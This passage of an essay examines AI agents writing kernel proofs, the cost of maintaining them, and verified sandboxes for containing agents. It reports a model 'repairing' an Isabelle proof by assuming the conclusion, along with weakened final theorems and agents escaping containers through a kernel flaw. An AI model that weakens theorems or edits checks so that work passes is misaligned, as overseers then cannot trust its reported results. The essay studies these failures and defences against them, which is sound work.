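But that model covers only ordinary programs. The theorem assumes that the kernel never refuses certain requests for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. A kernel proof can't assume either, since the kernel itself hands out memory and prevents interference. The proof also needs models of page tables, interrupts and devices. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to write the device models themselves.

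Bugs can also exist in software that the proof relies on but does not cover. In a blog post about fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, kirancodes describes finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code for compiled Lean programs, which the zlib proof did not cover. Researchers are now working on such assumptions about a program's environment. *Pre-QED* (2026), for example, is about specifying that environment for verification by agents, and has an accompanying set of challenges for others to try.

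### Choosing abstractions

The xv6 agents needed human help to find the right concepts, and even when people supply the concepts, a proof can take agents a lot of time. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs of 22 theorems about parts of a decompression library. Work on one function, lzma_decode, took 1,595 agent sessions. People controlled the models and specifications, while agents wrote the proofs and updated the files affected by approved changes.

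When a proof attempt fails, a person may need to work out whether the agent should try again or the statement itself is wrong. In the page example, release can't be proved safe without the one-address rule, so an agent that keeps trying without it will only use up tokens.

### Machine time for checking

Checking finished proofs costs little. At the speed of the xv6 build, a 24-core machine could check the 180 million lines of proof about open-source libraries in around 150 hours. Even at ten cents per core-hour, that would cost under $400. Because the libraries are separate, many machines could check them at once.

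Checking costs more while agents are still working on a proof, because they may run the proof assistant many times before they succeed. Zhang and colleagues had their model write whole proofs in one attempt partly to avoid these repeated runs. Agents may also have to wait for proofs to be rechecked after an early definition changes, as people working on seL4 did, but agents aren't paid a salary while they wait.

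### When a proof passes because the theorem changed

A proof assistant checks that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't know whether this is the theorem the developer wanted. Suppose the proof about release breaks and an agent has to repair it. It could do this:

```
original:   if the ownership rule holds before release,
            then it holds afterwards

"repaired": if the ownership rule holds before release
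            and it holds afterwards,
            then it holds afterwards
```

If the agent added the theorem's conclusion to the assumptions, Isabelle would immediately and correctly accept the new version, but the theorem would be useless. The agent could get the same result by weakening the conclusion or by redefining the ownership rule so that it is always true.

In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) report asking a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to repair a proof without changing the theorem. The model added the desired conclusion as an assumption, and Isabelle accepted the result.

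Their tool, CAPRI, prevents this with a contract, a short file that specifies which part of the project the model may edit. For a proof repair, this is normally the text between two markers around the broken proof. The contract also names the theorem and lists forbidden commands such as "sorry", which skips a proof. CAPRI then applies two separate tests:

```
build:     Isabelle accepts the whole project
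contract:  every byte outside the editable part is unchanged,
           the named theorem is still there,
           and no forbidden command appears
```

A repair counts only if it passes both checks. The contract test requires everything outside the markers to match exactly, so it rejects even harmless reformatting there. This is because an exact comparison is easier to trust than a judgement about which changes matter. The checking program has not been proved correct, so anyone relying on the result has to trust it too.

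Woodcock and colleagues tried five ways of using the model on twelve broken proofs, three times each. The last column counts repairs that Isabelle accepted even though the model had changed protected text.

| Model could edit | Attempts | First request included Isabelle's error | Valid repairs out of 36 | Invalid repairs accepted by Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 1 | No | 22 | 0 |
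| Whole file | 1 | Yes | 24 | 0 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | Yes | 31 | 3 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | No | 32 | 3 |
| Proof only | Up to 4 | Yes | 29 | 0 |

Isabelle accepted 144 repairs, of which six, about 4 percent, broke the contract. All six came from the two rows where the model could edit the whole file and try again after a failure, making up nearly 9 percent of the 69 repairs accepted there. Letting the model edit only the proof prevented the problem and produced only two fewer valid repairs than the most similar alternative.

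The valid repairs were cheap. The 180 runs used about 2 million tokens, or roughly 14,000 for each valid repair, which would cost about 36 cents even if every token were priced as Opus 5 output. But the twelve proofs were small and came from the researchers' own projects. Six were real past failures, and the other six were working proofs that the researchers had deleted. With several attempts, the model always restored the deleted proofs, but it repaired the real failures in only 11 to 14 of 18 runs.

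A weakened lemma is often discovered because a later proof depends on the original version, as happened in the xv6 project. But no later proof depends on the final theorem, so a weakened version of it can go unnoticed.

*Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on software that controls the water level in two connected tanks. The researchers began with nine files and ten unfinished proofs, and used ChatGPT to look for the missing arguments. The project grew to sixteen files. Isabelle accepted them all, and none contained "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. When the researchers compared the result with their original plan, they found that 16 of the 100 original definitions and statements had changed.

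The final theorem was supposed to show that the controller meets four requirements: the tanks don't overflow, the water settles at the right level in time, it stays there, and the system performs acceptably for enough of the time. The finished version assumed the last three instead of proving them. Another change allowed the water to reach the top of a tank, although the original requirement was that it stay below the top.

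Some of the 16 changes were reasonable because they filled gaps in the original plan. The researchers then rebuilt the project under contracts and completed all ten proofs within the original nine files. They have yet to show that the controller's actual runs satisfy the conditions that the final theorem assumes.

For a kernel, this kind of contract would work best on optimisations that leave the specification unchanged, because it can then protect the entire specification and nobody has to reread it. A new feature usually changes the specification, so someone has to let the agent edit it and then has to decide whether the new version is right. CAPRI can show that an edit stayed within its permitted area, but not that a new definition means what was intended.

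### Is the specification now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of abstractions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise. Their example is a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had an AI model translate one of Anthropic's software packages into Lean, and a few short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show that the code is correct. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, about proofs of the company's own cryptographic protocols, also reports that writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs.

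Leip is more optimistic. It argues that nobody needs to read the proofs, however long they are. People still need to review the statements about each program, but these are much shorter. The proof checker and the processor model also need careful review, but many projects can share that work.

The xv6 figures support this. At 100 lines an hour, reading the definitions behind the console theorem would take about 46 hours. The RISC-V model would take another 212 hours, but anyone verifying software for that processor can use the same model. Reading both would take much less than a person-year.

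Specifications were a small part of the effort when people wrote the proofs. For seL4, they took about half a person-year, or 2 percent of the effort for the correctness proof. For xv6, half a person-year would be more than half of the maximum effort the project could have taken. Specification may therefore be the new bottleneck simply because the proofs now take so much less work.

Some projects can avoid most of this work. Anthropic and Theorem reused existing tests, so one kind of property covered all 239 entry points. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes programs that generate specifications for a whole class of tasks, so each additional task needs no human effort. A kernel could reuse general properties such as memory safety in this way, but someone still has to describe what each system call should do.

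Reading a specification is also much easier than noticing what is missing from it, as the empty crash theorem in the xv6 project showed. Leip's x86 theorem allows the program to crash during start-up, before it reaches its own code. The post says so, but a hurried reader of the formal statement could miss it. Even a small share of a huge project can be a lot to read. If the 1 percent that people reviewed for Signal refers to six million lines of Lean, they reviewed 60,000 lines, more than twice as much as someone needs to read to understand the xv6 theorem.

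DeepMind also tested its specification in a way that kernel developers could copy. In a separate copy of the code, the team restored two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. Schock reports that AlphaProof Code proved the altered version insecure in both cases. If it had proved either version secure, the specification would have been too weak.

In the page example, a developer could add code that wipes each page before its next owner receives it, prove the kernel correct, and then delete the wiping code. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't rule out leaking old data. Agents could run thousands of such tests cheaply, but somebody must first think of each risk to test for, such as passwords left in memory.

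## Could AI agents run on verified isolation by default?

Some AI agents already run partly on verified isolation. Every virtual machine on Amazon's Graviton5 servers runs above the Nitro Isolation Engine, whose proof covers the core calls for managing virtual machines. Most agents in late 2026 still run on software that nobody has proved correct. The main obstacles are keeping a large kernel's proof current or, on a small kernel, providing the software and graphics processors that agents need. The price of the first proof matters less, because a small kernel's proof costs very little per server.

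### What keeps agents apart now

An AI agent uses a language model, usually running on graphics processors in a data centre, to generate commands, such as those to run a test or install a package. The commands run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. Kernels and hypervisors matter mostly for the sandbox.

Containers made with tools such as Docker, Podman or Bubblewrap share the host machine's Linux kernel. When a command in one of them opens a file, that kernel handles the request. Linux gives each container its own view of files, processes and the network, and can refuse system calls that the container doesn't need. Because the kernel enforces the isolation, a bug in any part of it that the agent can reach may let the agent escape.

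gVisor puts another kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that implements Linux's system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of requests to the host. An agent has to break gVisor first and then attack the host through what is left. The extra step slows down programs that make many system calls, and some Linux software doesn't work on it.

Firecracker starts a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and that kernel opens files for the agent. KVM, the hypervisor in the host's Linux kernel, keeps the virtual machines apart with help from the processor. An agent that takes over its own kernel is still inside the virtual machine.

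A cloud instance is a virtual machine rented from a provider, whose hypervisor separates it from other customers' instances. A customer who runs fifty agents in containers inside one instance still depends on an ordinary Linux kernel to separate the agents from each other.

*Containment Verification* (2026) describes Bubblewrap, Firecracker, Docker and Podman as "operationally audited rather than formally verified". SecurityWeek reported that agents in an OpenAI environment used a known Linux kernel flaw in July 2026 to act outside their container.

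A proved kernel would fix only part of the problem. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) divides a sandbox into seven layers, and isolating the computation is only the first. Others control the network, protect data, monitor the agent and govern what it may do. An agent with a valid password can delete a database without breaking any isolation. *Containment Verification* is about proving the layer through which an agent acts on the outside world. It leaves operating system bugs to the sandbox underneath, so this kind of proof would complement a kernel proof.

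### Proving Linux and keeping it proved

Proving Linux itself correct would let agents keep their software, drivers and speed, but Linux has about 45 million lines of code, no complete specification, and a constant stream of changes.

Nobody can give a sensible price for a first proof of Linux. At the xv6 project's $35 to $51 per line, with tokens at list price, it would cost $1.6 to $2.3 billion. If effort grows with the square of code size, as it seems to within seL4, extrapolating from xv6 gives more than $10 trillion. The quadratic estimate is surely too high, because much of Linux consists of drivers that have little to do with one another, and any one server uses only a fraction of them. But the core of the kernel is tightly connected, so the linear estimate is probably too low.

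That core is also growing. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* reports that Linux's scheduler grew from about 11,000 lines in 2011 to over 30,000 in version 6.12, which makes the scheduler alone more than three times the size of seL4.

This estimate of the upkeep assumes that the first proof exists and that Linux takes in 70,000 changes a year, each needing one day of coding. The seL4 team needed two to three days of proof work for a small optimisation that took about a day to write. The number of changes and the coding time are round assumptions, and halving either one halves the estimate of human work.

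```
re-proving:   70,000 × 2 to 3 days   =  140,000 to 210,000 days a year
at 220 days:                            about 640 to 950 person-years a year
```

At the seL4 team's 2014 rate of $139,000 per person-year, this would cost $88 to $133 million a year. The companies that depend on Linux could afford that, but finding several hundred proof engineers would be harder. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* treats the supply of experts as a main limit. It urges philanthropists to increase the number of experts and how many critical systems each can secure, for example through a fellowship that trains people quickly.

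With agents, the estimate falls sharply. The 25 measured updates to the xv6 source averaged 1.58 hours of agent time and 6.3 prompts.

```
agent time:   70,000 × 1.58 hours    =  about 111,000 hours a year
prompts:      70,000 × 6.3           =  about 440,000 a year
```

That is 13 agents working around the clock. If each prompt takes a person five minutes, prompting would take about 21 person-years. At the xv6 project's list-price cost of $48 to $97 per agent hour, the tokens would cost $5 to $11 million. Adding the human time at the same 2014 rate brings the total to roughly $8 to $14 million a year, about a tenth of the cost without agents.

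The size of the proof is the most obvious of several reasons to distrust this number. If a proof of all of Linux had the same ratio of proof to code as xv6's, it would have nearly 11 billion lines, and a 24-core machine checking at the same speed would take about a year to check it once. Splitting the work among many machines and reusing the results for unchanged parts could help, but a change to a central definition would still be very slow to check.

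The repairs would also interfere with each other. With 70,000 changes a year, one arrives every seven and a half minutes, while the average repair takes 95 minutes. About 13 repairs would be under way at any moment, each to a proof that the others were changing, which the xv6 project never had to handle.

Disruptive changes are rare but can take a long time to re-prove. seL4's reply capabilities, for example, took about 12 person-months. If one Linux change in a thousand were like that, those 70 changes would take people 70 person-years. Nobody has measured how long agents would need. New features also need new specifications, which somebody has to read.

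The estimate could also be too high for a particular server, because many Linux changes affect only drivers or processors that the server doesn't use. A proof of that server's configuration would need no repair after those changes, as is already the case for seL4, so it might need far fewer than 70,000 repairs in total. Even so, the estimate covers only upkeep and excludes the cost of the first proof, which would be thousands of times larger than any existing kernel proof.

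### An ordinary Linux guest on a verified hypervisor

A verified hypervisor avoids this work because its theorem doesn't depend on what the guest does. The guest can be any version of Linux, including one an attacker controls, so Linux can change every seven and a half minutes without affecting the proof.

There is much less code to prove. SeKVM's trusted core has 3,800 lines and took two person-years to verify. Someone still has to port the proof to each new type of processor and repair it when the hypervisor changes. Saidi writes that AWS will maintain its proofs as it adds features to the Nitro Isolation Engine.

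For a large provider, the first proof costs next to nothing per machine. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* gives $350 per line for seL4's 8,500 lines. Suppose a provider pays that much for a verified hypervisor and installs it on 100,000 servers:

```
8,500 lines × $350             =  about $3 million
$3 million ÷ 100,000 servers   =  about $30 per server
```

Over a five-year life, that is $6 per server per year. Upkeep could easily cost more. Ten proof engineers at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, would add $25 per server per year. With only 1,000 servers, the first proof would cost $3,000 per server and upkeep would add $2,500 per server per year, which few small hosting companies would pay.

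Cheap AI proofs would make little difference to a large provider. If the first proof cost as much as the xv6 project's total of $233,000 to $338,000, a provider with 100,000 servers would pay $2 to $3 per server instead of $30. AI could matter more for keeping the proof current, and for companies with few machines.

Even a small loss of speed can cost more than the proof. If a verified hypervisor makes a $10,000 server 1 percent slower, the provider loses $100 worth of capacity, over three times the cost of the proof per server. On a $300,000 server full of graphics processors, the same slowdown costs $3,000.

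Reserving a processor core for each agent may cost even more. A verified boundary between two agents requires each to have its own virtual machine directly on the verified hypervisor. Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model's next reply, so ordinary sandbox services let many of them share a core. Suppose each agent uses a core 5 percent of the time. A 192-core server could then serve up to 3,840 agents if they share cores and memory allows, but only 192 if each has its own. On a $10,000 server, that is $52 of hardware per agent instead of $2.60. A verified hypervisor could also let virtual machines share cores, but one agent might then learn something about another through timing leaks, which confidentiality proofs mostly don't cover.

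An agent loses fairly little by running on verified isolation. Its Linux software keeps working, although Graviton5 requires the Arm version. Devices are a bigger problem because the Nitro proof doesn't yet cover PCI device management.

### Rebuilding the agent's services on seL4

The agent could also run on seL4 without Linux. seL4 is already proved for several processor architectures, so the kernel wouldn't have to be proved from scratch, and LionsOS provides drivers, networking and file storage on top of it.

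Even so, this route requires the most new software. Coding agents use shells, compilers, Python packages and web browsers, which are written for Linux or something close to it. LionsOS is for embedded systems, whose designers know the full set of components in advance. It can load some programs later, but its developers say they don't yet aim to support cloud servers. LionsOS also has no proof of its own yet, so the agent's services would still need to be proved correct.

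Companies have put seL4 in autonomous military aircraft and, more recently, in commercial electric cars, but more than a decade after the proof it was still not widely used. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* attributes this to seL4's low-level design, which makes it hard to use. Programs have to manage all the machine's physical memory themselves, including the kernel's, and several companies seem to have abandoned seL4 projects after a few years. The seL4 developers also consider it generally infeasible to write every device driver from scratch.

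Speed is less of an obstacle, given how LionsOS performed compared with Linux. But a server with 192 cores would need the multicore version of seL4 that Proofcraft is still verifying.

A mixed design looks more practical. LionsOS allows a virtual machine to manage its own share of the resources, so the agent could keep its Linux tools in a virtual machine while a few sensitive services ran directly on seL4. One of these services might hold the agent's passwords and add them to approved network requests, so the agent never sees them. Proving a 1,000-line service of this kind correct would cost $35,000 to $51,000 at the xv6 rate, or about $362,000 at seL4's 2014 rate.

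| | Prove Linux | Linux guest on a verified hypervisor | Agent services on seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prove | The whole kernel, after writing its specification | An isolation core of a few thousand lines | The services; seL4 itself is proved on one core |
| To port | The proof, to each processor | The proof, to each processor | The agent's tools and many drivers |
| To maintain | A repair for most relevant changes to Linux | Repairs when the core changes | The kernel proof and one for each verified service |
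| What the agent loses | Nothing | Cheap sharing of cores; devices the proof doesn't cover | Most existing software, unless it keeps a Linux guest |

### Graphics processors

An agent that trains models or analyses images may need a graphics processor (GPU) in its sandbox. The usual GPU drivers are written for systems such as Linux, so a Linux guest can use them, but LionsOS can't without a lot of extra work. A GPU can also access memory directly, and neither the Nitro proof nor seL4's covers the part of the system that limits this access, so an agent with a GPU relies on unproved isolation in both cases.

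To save money, the program that runs the agent's model combines requests from many customers on the same GPU. If two requests start with the same text, it can reuse the stored results for that part. A bug in this bookkeeping could send one customer's data to another. Even a perfect hypervisor can't prevent this, because it all happens inside one program.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project to verify such a program. Researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, plan to prove that a fast implementation with these optimisations refines a simple mathematical description of what the model computes. ARIA, a British research funding agency, funds the project.

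A full proof would also have to cover the code that runs on the GPU. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that the company SF-Tensor is using Lean to define the meaning of PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language for GPU programs. This work is at an early stage compared with the work on ordinary processors.

### What unproved code costs

Unproved code costs money too, and there is now a figure for the cost of finding its flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run of an automated system had found 948 Linux flaws that allow privilege escalation, in which a program gains rights it shouldn't have. The run cost $1.2 million in model use and also produced patches. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

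This is bad news for anyone who relies on a shared Linux kernel to confine agents. A container's restrictions may prevent an agent from exploiting some of these flaws, but judging by their number, years of testing and review had missed a great many. Many attackers could afford to look for more at that price.

Defenders can also run the same search and fix what it finds. Repeating it every three months at the same price would cost $4.8 million a year, less than the most optimistic estimate above for keeping a Linux proof current, and would require no initial proof. People would still have to review the patches. At half a day each, 948 patches would take a little over two person-years. Every server would also stay exposed until its operator installed them.

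For Linux itself, searching and patching is therefore the better value at present. But it can't establish that no flaws remain, and developers keep adding code that could contain new ones. The comparison is different for a hypervisor core of a few thousand lines. seL4's entire correctness proof cost about two and a half times as much as OpenAI's run, and it ruled out implementation bugs in all the code it covered, provided its assumptions hold.

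### Is cheaper hardening enough?

Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods researchers in 2026, and Irving has called for more ambition in this area. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the survey's question as whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure" the infrastructure that AI runs on. Few people doubt that verification can improve some part of that infrastructure, but people disagree about whether it would improve security enough to be worth doing before cheaper measures.

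Anthropic's researchers argue that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer sufficient, and that software needs proofs. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the model that wrote its proofs, but OpenAI's result supports the first half of the argument. The ARIA programme that funds Keystone says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a proof checker can reject whatever the AI gets wrong.

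Most agents don't yet use even the good unproved options, which is the case for cheaper hardening. Bugcrowd, a security company, analysed a 2026 Linux kernel flaw that put sandboxes that share a kernel at the highest risk, while gVisor and Firecracker were unaffected. Moving agents into small virtual machines would have protected them from that flaw without any proof. ITOps Times recommends this step and adds that a hypervisor written in a memory-safe language such as Rust avoids many of the remaining bugs, since memory errors cause over half of the vulnerabilities in low-level systems. akingscote would run gVisor inside a larger system with monitoring throughout, and thinks off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own machine.

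Partial proofs are another option that takes little effort. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) proposes using the Z3 solver to check sandbox code for particular kinds of arithmetic error, without trying to prove the code correct. In the page example, this check might catch the request for page −1. It would miss the error in the release operation, where the arithmetic is correct but an old table entry still points to a freed page.

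Security specialists seem to rate verification as important but not urgent. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance, behind permission frameworks for agents (third) and confidential computing (fourth). It was not among the six most cost-effective priorities, which included incident response plans and better sharing of threat information.

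That ranking covers all of AI security, including the theft of models by foreign governments, so it doesn't directly compare a verified hypervisor with Firecracker. Its "formal verification" category also goes beyond isolation to include goals such as proving that an AI system can't carry out certain dangerous actions, which is far more ambitious than proving facts about a small hypervisor. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, harshly criticises some of the larger ambitions but broadly favours formally verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

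The hardening camp is right that the first step is to give every agent its own small virtual machine. This provides most of the benefit immediately and prepares for a verified hypervisor, which can only protect agents in separate virtual machines. But the layers people now rely on are also unproved, and AI can search them for flaws too. An attacker who faces two layers can search each one separately, so the costs of the two searches add instead of multiplying. gVisor and Firecracker are much smaller than Linux, so finding a flaw in them is probably much harder than OpenAI's $1,280 suggests. That difficulty could fall quickly as models improve, while a theorem about a fixed piece of code doesn't get weaker.

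Buyers should still ask what a provider has proved. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field and thinks AI has already made it mainstream, but doesn't trust a system just because someone calls it formally verified. People use the phrase for very different things, and verified systems can still have bugs. A sandbox service could truthfully advertise a verified hypervisor while running all its customers' agents in containers inside one virtual machine.

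### What "default" would mean

A cloud provider offers verified isolation by default if customers get it without asking. AWS has done this on Graviton5 for the operations its proof covers. A stronger default would include machines with x86 processors and GPUs, and the proof would cover attached devices. It would also apply to the provider's own services for running agents, so that two agents never share an unproved kernel. A large provider should be able to afford the first proof, at around $30 per server. Extending the proof to more processors and devices and maintaining it for years could cost considerably more.

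An AI company can require each of its agents to run in a separate virtual machine on verified isolation unless someone approves an exception. It could rent suitable machines today for agents that don't need a GPU. The requirement matters as much as the technology. *Guillotine* (2025), a proposal for a hypervisor to contain dangerous AI models, includes a policy layer because such a system works only if the models are forced to run on it. Exceptions would be common at first, especially for testing agents' hacking skills. Such testing, akingscote argues, needs a whole system of defences, which a company may have to build itself.

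The company could go much further for its most valuable models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained models against the most capable governments. They would be strictly divided into parts, with formally verified protocols for communication between them and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Their limited connectivity and fixed software may suit a model that only answers questions, but a coding agent that needs to install a new package every few minutes couldn't work there.

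A small developer usually runs an agent on a laptop in whatever sandbox comes with it, such as Bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on a Mac. The developer could instead rent a Graviton5 instance for each agent, which would be less convenient, but is unlikely to verify a hypervisor. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one formal methods specialist who produced a large body of machine-checked work with a fleet of AI agents and measured what it cost, but the paper doesn't claim that others could do the same. For most small developers, verified isolation will become the default only when the makers of operating systems and coding agents include it and turn it on.
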